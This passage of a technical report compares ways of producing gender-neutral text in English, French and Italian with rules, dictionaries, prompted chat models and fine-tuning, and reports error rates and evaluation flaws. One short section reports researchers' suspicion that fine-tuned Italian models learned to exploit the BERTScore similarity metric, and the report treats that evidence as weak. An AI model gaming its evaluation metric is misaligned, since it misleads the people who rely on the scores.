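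The participants also judged whether each correction had added information that neutrality did not require. They thought 27% of GPT-4's corrections with the direct prompt had done so, and 28% of the editors' corrections, although GPT-4 generally added far more words. They may have been right that most of the extra words carried no information. Either way, an overall impression of quality is a poor test of whether a model has followed an instruction to change nothing else.

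Specific questions work better. The annotation guidelines in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* include separate questions on whether a rewrite keeps the core meaning and whether it expresses only the intended gender.

However, the guidelines set a low standard for meaning and accept minor additions and omissions. In their example, one sentence describes a seminar that inspired a woman and gave her confidence, and the other says that she felt motivated after a "woman-to-woman seminar". The guidelines count these as having the same meaning, although only the first mentions confidence and only the second says the seminar was between women. Better questions for an official document would be "Does the rewrite state anything that the original did not?" and "Does it leave anything out?"

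Readers should also see a random sample of the sentences that passed every check, because some may contain errors like the one about visitors.

### Checks for Italian

Most of these checks work less well in languages where neutral wording requires a paraphrase. "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" has six words, and its neutral version, "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione", has seven. The 10% rule would flag this correct rewrite because it is 17% longer, and a word-by-word comparison would flag nearly every word.

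An editor can instead check that names, numbers, dates and negations are unchanged, since a paraphrase rarely needs to alter them. This check would reveal a missing "non" ("not"). A language model can look for remaining gendered phrases, although GPT-4o overlooked many of them in partly neutral translations. A person still has to compare the meaning of each paraphrase with that of the original.

Rewrites can also be repetitive. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* notes that larger models often relied on a single strategy, such as adding "persona" ("person") every time. Each sentence may be acceptable alone, but a page full of "le persone iscritte", "le persone interessate" and "le persone assunte" is tiring to read. Counting "persona" and "persone" across the whole document would reveal this repetition, which a sentence-by-sentence check would miss.

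## Combining a model with rules, word lists or training

Word lists, rules and fine-tuning can prevent some errors that checking a rewrite would catch only afterwards, either by making a decision in place of the model or by changing how the model makes it.

### GeNRe's dictionary and rules

Doyen and Todirascu designed their French system, GeNRe, to replace masculine plurals with collective nouns. For example, "lectorat" ("readership") can replace the masculine generic "lecteurs" ("readers"). "Lectorat" is also grammatically masculine, but its gender doesn't depend on the gender of the people in the group.

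GeNRe's dictionary has 315 entries, each pairing a collective noun with a masculine plural. More than half of them (164) are words for the speakers of a language, such as "anglophonie", so the dictionary covers less than its size suggests. Doyen and Todirascu left out ambiguous nouns such as "troupe", which can refer to soldiers or actors.

One of their examples is "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal chaque mois" ("Avid readers fund the newspaper every month"). The program finds "lecteurs" in its dictionary, then uses a parser and extra rules to identify "les", "assidus" and "financent" as the words that agree with it. All three have to change because the replacement, "lectorat" ("readership"), is singular.

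| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal chaque mois. |
| Noun from the dictionary | Les *lectorat* assidus financent le journal chaque mois. |
| Article | *Le* lectorat assidus financent le journal chaque mois. |
| Adjective | Le lectorat *assidu* financent le journal chaque mois. |
| Verb | Le lectorat assidu *finance* le journal chaque mois. |

Another rule shortens "le" or "la" before a vowel, as in "l'armée" ("the army"). If a sentence contains no noun from the dictionary, the program returns it unchanged.

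The program's weak point is grammatical agreement. On average across two sets of test sentences, it found 83% of the words that had to agree with the new noun, and 77% of the words it selected were correct. It then gave about 75% of the agreeing words the right form. In one sentence, it replaced "les citoyens" ("the citizens") with "la citoyenneté" ("the citizenry") but left the verb in the plural, "seront", where French requires the singular "sera".

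### Three prompts for Claude 3 Opus

Doyen and Todirascu tried three ways of adding a chat model because chat models are good at grammatical agreement. They used Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, with three examples in every prompt.

With one prompt, Claude had to find the masculine generics and choose the collective nouns itself. Another prompt listed each masculine noun with its replacement from the dictionary. The last prompt contained the rules' output and an instruction to correct the grammar.

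The test set had 250 sentences from Wikipedia and 250 from the European Parliament, with reference rewrites written by hand. The table shows word error rates.

| Method | Wikipedia | European Parliament | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text left unchanged | 12.61% | 12.45% | 12.53% |
| Claude chooses the noun | 13.87% | 10.71% | 12.29% |
| Claude corrects the rules' output | 11.28% | 8.99% | 10.14% |
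| Claude receives the noun from the dictionary | 4.70% | 4.20% | 4.45% |
| Rules alone | 4.03% | 3.81% | 3.92% |

Doyen and Todirascu print 3.81% as the rules' average, but the two figures above average 3.92%.

The prompts with and without dictionary nouns used the same three examples, so naming the nouns accounts for the drop from 12.29% to 4.45%. This information helped because it gave Claude both the word to change and its replacement.

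When Claude chose the noun itself, it sometimes picked one with the wrong meaning. It changed a king's debt to "marchands" ("merchants") into a debt to "négoce" ("trade"). In another sentence, it changed a commander's "navires" ("ships") to "flotte" ("fleet"), although "navires" doesn't refer to people and needed no gender-neutral replacement.

With the nouns supplied, Claude did about as well as the rules. It had a slightly higher word error rate but a better BLEU score (93.5, against 92.9). It also avoided some of the rules' agreement errors. For example, the rules produced the plural verb "restaient" ("remained") for the Protestant army, where Claude used the singular "restait".

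Claude could also ignore a dictionary noun that did not fit. In a sentence about election candidates, most of whom were "représentants" ("representatives") of the Kurdish community, the rules substituted "représentation", which made no sense. Claude kept "représentants", which is still masculine but fits the sentence.

#### Why correcting the rules' output made it worse

Asking Claude to fix the grammar of a rule-based rewrite raised the word error rate against the references from 3.92% to 10.14%. Claude must therefore have changed at least six words in every hundred, since fewer edits could not have raised the rate that much.

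The likely cause is the prompt, which included an instruction to correct the grammar but no mention of gender and no instruction to keep the collective nouns. In one output, Claude wrote "les rebelles cachés" ("the hidden rebels"), with a masculine adjective, where the reference had "la rébellion cachée" ("the hidden rebellion"). To someone correcting French without knowing the purpose, "rebels" is the more natural word for people hiding in the mountains.

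A better prompt would list the nouns that must stay and allow changes only to the words that agree with them. Doyen and Todirascu did not test such a prompt. A program could also enforce the restriction by rejecting any correction that removes a collective noun.

### Whether the test favours the dictionary

The rules, the best prompt and the test all drew on the same dictionary. Doyen and Todirascu found their test sentences by searching for masculine plurals listed in it, so the rules never lost points for a missing entry. In ordinary documents, the rules would miss many masculine generics, including every singular one, such as "un professeur" ("a teacher").

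Scoring against the references also favours one kind of neutral wording. A model might rewrite the sentence about readers as "Les personnes qui lisent assidûment financent le journal chaque mois" ("People who read avidly fund the newspaper every month"). This is neutral French, but its word error rate against the eight-word reference is 75%. Leaving the masculine original unchanged would give a better rate, 50%.

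Even "aux rebelles" ("to the rebels") can count as an error, although neither word marks gender. Claude used it in a sentence about rice deliveries, where the rules produced "à la rébellion" ("to the rebellion"), which was probably in the reference too.

The error analysis does not show how much this matters. GPT-4o mini labelled Claude's errors by comparing each output with the same references, and it found 238 errors of meaning when Claude chose the nouns itself. Human annotators checked the other systems, and they often disagreed about whether a collective noun made sense. Of the rewrites that at least one annotator marked as not making sense, both marked only 55% for Wikipedia and 27% for the parliamentary text.

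Some references also change the meaning. In one, an instruction to inform the members of the European Parliament who are responsible for agriculture becomes an instruction to inform the European Parliament responsible for agriculture, which is a much larger audience.

The comparison between the rules and the dictionary prompt is reasonably fair because both had the same nouns. The 12.29% for Claude's own choices probably makes them look worse than they were, though some, such as "négoce" and "flotte", were clearly wrong. A fairer test would use references from several people who had not seen the dictionary and score neutrality and meaning separately.

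Editors can include a word list in the prompt. A program can check the text against the list and add "replace 'chairman' with 'chair'" only when "chairman" occurs. This is useful even with a stronger model, because many nouns have several correct replacements. GeNRe's dictionary lists "armée", "bataillon", "infanterie" and "régiment" for "soldats" ("soldiers"), and the right choice depends on the context or an editor's judgment.

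### When the model goes first

*GATE X-E* includes a method that reverses the roles of the model and the rules. The model writes the neutral version of an English translation, and rules derive the masculine and feminine versions from it.

This order suits English grammar. Rewriting feminine text as neutral requires judgement because "her" can become "them" or "their", but each form of "they" has only one masculine and one feminine counterpart, so rewriting neutral text as either requires none.

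| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | She gave her her umbrella. |
| Neutral, from the model | They gave them their umbrella. |
| Masculine, from rules | He gave him his umbrella. |

A rule applied directly to the original text would have to determine whether each "her" becomes "him" or "his". The model's output already distinguishes the two cases by using "them" for the first and "their" for the second.

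The rules still need the original sentence to determine which pronouns to change. For example, the neutral version of "She told the nurses that they could leave" is "They told the nurses that they could leave", and only the first "they", which replaced "she", should become "he". The original also supplies the verb forms, so no grammar rule is needed to change "are" back to "is" in "They are late".

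Any mistake the model makes in the neutral version carries over to the versions derived from it. If the model writes "they boss" instead of "their boss", the rules will produce "he boss" and "she boss", so the neutral version is worth checking first.

### Fine-tuning for the schwa

Fine-tuning has succeeded most clearly with the Italian schwa. Mainardi and colleagues wrote 2,278 pairs, each containing a gendered sentence and its schwa version. They trained several small models on about 90% of the pairs and compared these models with prompted chat models. The table shows the results for the best prompted model and the fine-tuned ones.

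| Model | Parameters | Method | Combined accuracy | Share of new forms misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 8 billion | 32 examples in the prompt | 30.82% | 45% |
| IT5-base | 220 million | Fine-tuning | **66.96%** | **19%** |
| BLOOM | 560 million | Fine-tuning | 47.56% | 27% |
| BLOOMZ | 560 million | Fine-tuning | 47.20% | 27% |
| mT0-base | 580 million | Fine-tuning | 21.82% | 27% |

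IT5-base got more than twice as many words right as Ministral, although it is about a thirty-sixth of the size. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 0.32% with examples in the prompt. Its advantage over the other small models may come from being originally trained specifically in Italian.

The researchers gave Ministral 32 examples and IT5-base about 2,050, and they did not test a large commercial model, so the results do not compare the best possible prompt with the best possible training. GPT-4 had reached 58.78% in the earlier translation test with eight examples, so a current model might match IT5-base without training.

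The training data also had no examples of sentences that should stay the same, because every sentence contained gendered words that needed the schwa. IT5-base still misused about one new form in five, and adding some unchanged sentences, as Sun and colleagues did in English, might have reduced these errors.

### Fine-tuning for established Italian

Neutral Italian that uses only established forms is harder to teach a model, because the model must paraphrase instead of using a new ending. Piergentili and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to produce this kind of Italian.

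They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a matrix of weights, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices that meet in a dimension *r*, the rank, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. Piergentili and colleagues set both *r* and *α* to 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many.

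#### A trade-off in the training data

The only suitable public data was a set of 162,778 sentence pairs that a language model had generated from a dictionary of masculine, feminine and neutral expressions. The set was made to train a program to label sentences as gendered or neutral, so it didn't matter if the two sentences in a pair had different content. But a rewriting model trained on such pairs learns to change content it should keep.

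The researchers therefore trained each model twice, once on all the pairs and once on the half with the highest BERTScores.

| Training data | Pairs | Average BERTScore of the pairs | Effect on neutrality | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 162,778 | 0.904 | Largest gains | Unrelated content, with scores below the human-level threshold |
| Most similar half | 81,389 | 0.970 | Smaller gains, and losses for two models | Scores stayed in the human range |

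When trained on all the data, four of the six models neutralised more sentences than the 57.2% Llama 3.3 70B reached with its best prompt, although they are five to nine times smaller. But their errors were more dangerous, because they invented content when rewriting gendered words, whereas prompted models had mostly left those words in place.

Models trained on the filtered data changed their input too little, probably because the two texts in each pair were too similar. The filtered pairs have an average BERTScore of 0.970, compared with 0.933 for professional rewrites and their originals. The filter removed many pairs with unrelated content, but it also removed many with the extensive rewording that neutral Italian often needs.

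Piergentili and colleagues also suspect that the models trained on filtered data learned to exploit BERTScore. They scored the outputs with a second similarity measure, BARTScore. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.907 for models trained on all the data and 0.679 for those trained on the filtered half.

This is weak evidence of exploitation, because excessive copying is enough to explain the results. When nearly all outputs are close copies of their originals, small and unimportant differences determine the ranking, so two measures could disagree even if neither were exploited.

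A filter could instead keep pairs with BERTScores near those of professional rewrites and check separately for added facts, but nobody has tested this. Piergentili and colleagues call for better parallel data so that open-weight models can catch up with GPT-4.1, which neutralised 89% of sentences with its best prompt.

### What the training pairs teach

A fine-tuned model learns the patterns its training pairs share, including their faults. Doyen and Todirascu trained two small French models on 120,000 pairs that GeNRe's rules had generated. Each model took about three hours to train on a single consumer graphics card. Their word error rates were 5.49% and 5.41%, compared with 3.92% for the rules.

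The French models corrected some of the agreement errors in the rules' output but also changed words that should have stayed the same. One wrote "Nebski" for the Russian name "Zemski", and the other dropped a letter from "main-d'œuvre" ("workforce").

#### The GENRE dataset

GENRE, in capitals, is an unrelated English dataset that Singh, Ghosh and colleagues published in 2024 in *From Pink and Blue to a Rainbow Hue!*. It contains 5,230 sexist sentences, mostly from Twitter, with rewrites by three annotators. The pairs are used to train models to soften sexism, a different task from removing gendered words.

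| Original | Rewrite in GENRE | Problem for gender-neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Women can't park. | Some individuals struggle with parking. | The claim changes from all women to some people |
| Just dress sexy and you will sign any contract. | Just dress confidently and you will sign any contract. | The original has no gendered word |
| She is a soured woman, she needs a man in her life! | She is unhappy, she may need support in her life! | Three gendered pronouns remain |

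Singh and colleagues trained a model called GENETT on these pairs. It reached a BLEU score of 54.1, compared with 48.5 for the best of ten older systems. They also tried ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 on 500 sentences and concluded that GENETT was better, but they published no score for ChatGPT.

They count it as an error that ChatGPT changed "her" to "their" in an insult about a woman's expression, but gender-neutral rewriting normally requires that change. Because the two tasks differ in this way, someone training a rewriter for official documents should not use GENRE as it is.

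#### The 2026 shared task

More recent work on English also relies on fine-tuning. For the July 2026 competition, Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan used LoRA to fine-tune on sentence pairs from the organisers.

Their entry scored exactly 80% on all three of the competition's measures, two for neutrality and one for quality. Such measures often conflict, so the judge, a language model with some human supervision, seems to have barely distinguished between them. The 80% is therefore a poor guide to whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

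For the competition's other task, replying to sexist statements, the team tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. The team derived the vector from the difference between biased and neutral sentences.

Steering was too imprecise for rewriting. All 47 outputs began with "People of all gender identities". "Boys are careless" became a statement that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility, which extends the insult to everyone. The researchers classified 25 of the 47 outputs as changing more than necessary.

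### Inclusively and the e-learning company

Inclusively is an Italian model for gender-neutral rewriting that anyone can download. Its developers fine-tuned a larger version of IT5, with 780 million parameters, for formal communications. It needs no prompt, because rewriting is the only task it performs.

Inclusively neutralised 38.8% of Piergentili and colleagues' 750 gendered sentences. That is higher than the average score of seven of the eleven prompted models, all of which are at least five times its size. The average BERTScore was 0.964, so Inclusively mostly failed by changing too little. Its training data is private, so it is hard to tell whether better training pairs or a larger model would help more.

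*Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) describes the needs of Piazza Copernico, a company that produces online training courses in Italy, where many clients have their own policies on inclusive language. The company wanted software that would flag gendered sentences and suggest alternatives, but leave every decision to the writer.

A manager, a developer and a content designer at the company answered written questions separately. All three preferred flags and suggestions to automatic changes. The company had already expressed that preference at the start of the project, so their agreement is limited evidence of what writers elsewhere would want.

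None of them selected time savings as a likely benefit. The manager and the content designer both worried that an inappropriate rewrite could go unnoticed. The developer wanted the tool to explain each suggestion, so that writers could learn from it and would not have to trust it blindly.

Privacy limited the choice of model. The company uses commercial models for creative projects without sensitive data, but prefers its own hardware when confidentiality matters. The manager said that the company might have to serve 400 people at once, which would require models of only 3 to 4 billion parameters. The smallest models that Piergentili and colleagues fine-tuned for established Italian have 8 billion parameters, at least twice as many.

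#### Finding the sentences to rewrite

A gender-neutral rewriting tool first has to detect gendered sentences. Piergentili compared a dedicated classifier of 110 million parameters with general language models on 1,900 sentences. The best general model was Qwen3 32B, which did better when it could also label a sentence as not mentioning people.

| Type of sentence | Number | Classifier correct | Qwen3 32B correct |
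|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | 750 | 76.7% | 81.5% |
| Neutral, mentions people | 750 | 89.5% | 77.5% |
| Does not mention people | 400 | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| All | 1,900 | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Piergentili recommends the classifier because it is more accurate overall and nearly 300 times smaller than Qwen3. The classifier missed about 175 gendered sentences and raised about 99 false alarms, while Qwen3 missed about 139 and raised about 185. But Qwen3 may be the better choice if missing a gendered sentence is worse than flagging a neutral one and the hardware can run it.

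Errors in detection and rewriting add up. If the classifier finds 76.7% of gendered sentences and Llama 3.3 70B neutralises 57.2% of those, only 44% of the gendered sentences end up neutral, assuming that the errors are independent. GPT-4.1's best score of 89% would raise this to 68%. Sending every sentence to the rewriter would avoid the loss from detection, but it would cost more, and the model might damage sentences that were already neutral.

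### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for common situations. It assumes that someone tests the method on a sample of the real documents first.

| Situation | Starting point | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large volume of English, mostly pronouns | Rules | Verbs far from the pronoun, and people whose gender should stay |
| A few English documents with nouns and known people | A strong chat model with examples and a word list | Lost or altered content |
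| French text about groups | A chat model with collective nouns from a dictionary | Whether each noun fits the sentence |
| Established Italian that can leave the organisation | A strong commercial model with examples | The meaning of every paraphrase |
| Confidential Italian documents | A local classifier and a fine-tuned open-weight model | Invented content and missed sentences |
| Large volume of Italian with the schwa | A small fine-tuned model | Schwas on words that should not have them |

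A fine-tuned model can need little computing power to run but a lot of work to prepare. If writing each schwa pair takes two minutes, the 2,278 pairs in Mainardi and colleagues' dataset would take about 76 hours to write. IT5-base's output needs about 45 fewer corrections than Ministral's for every 100 words that need the schwa. If each correction takes ten seconds, the time saved would match the time spent writing the pairs after about 21,000 sentences like those in the test. An organisation that adopts the same conventions could reuse the published pairs and save most of that work.

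The kind of errors a method makes matters as much as the number. Researchers preparing millions of sentences to train a language model can tolerate an occasional "they sings". In a contract, a missing condition could do far more harm than a leftover "he", so if the contract is in English, rules that change only the listed words are safer than a slightly more accurate model. In Italian, where rules cannot supply the paraphrases, a model can suggest the wording, but a person should approve each change.
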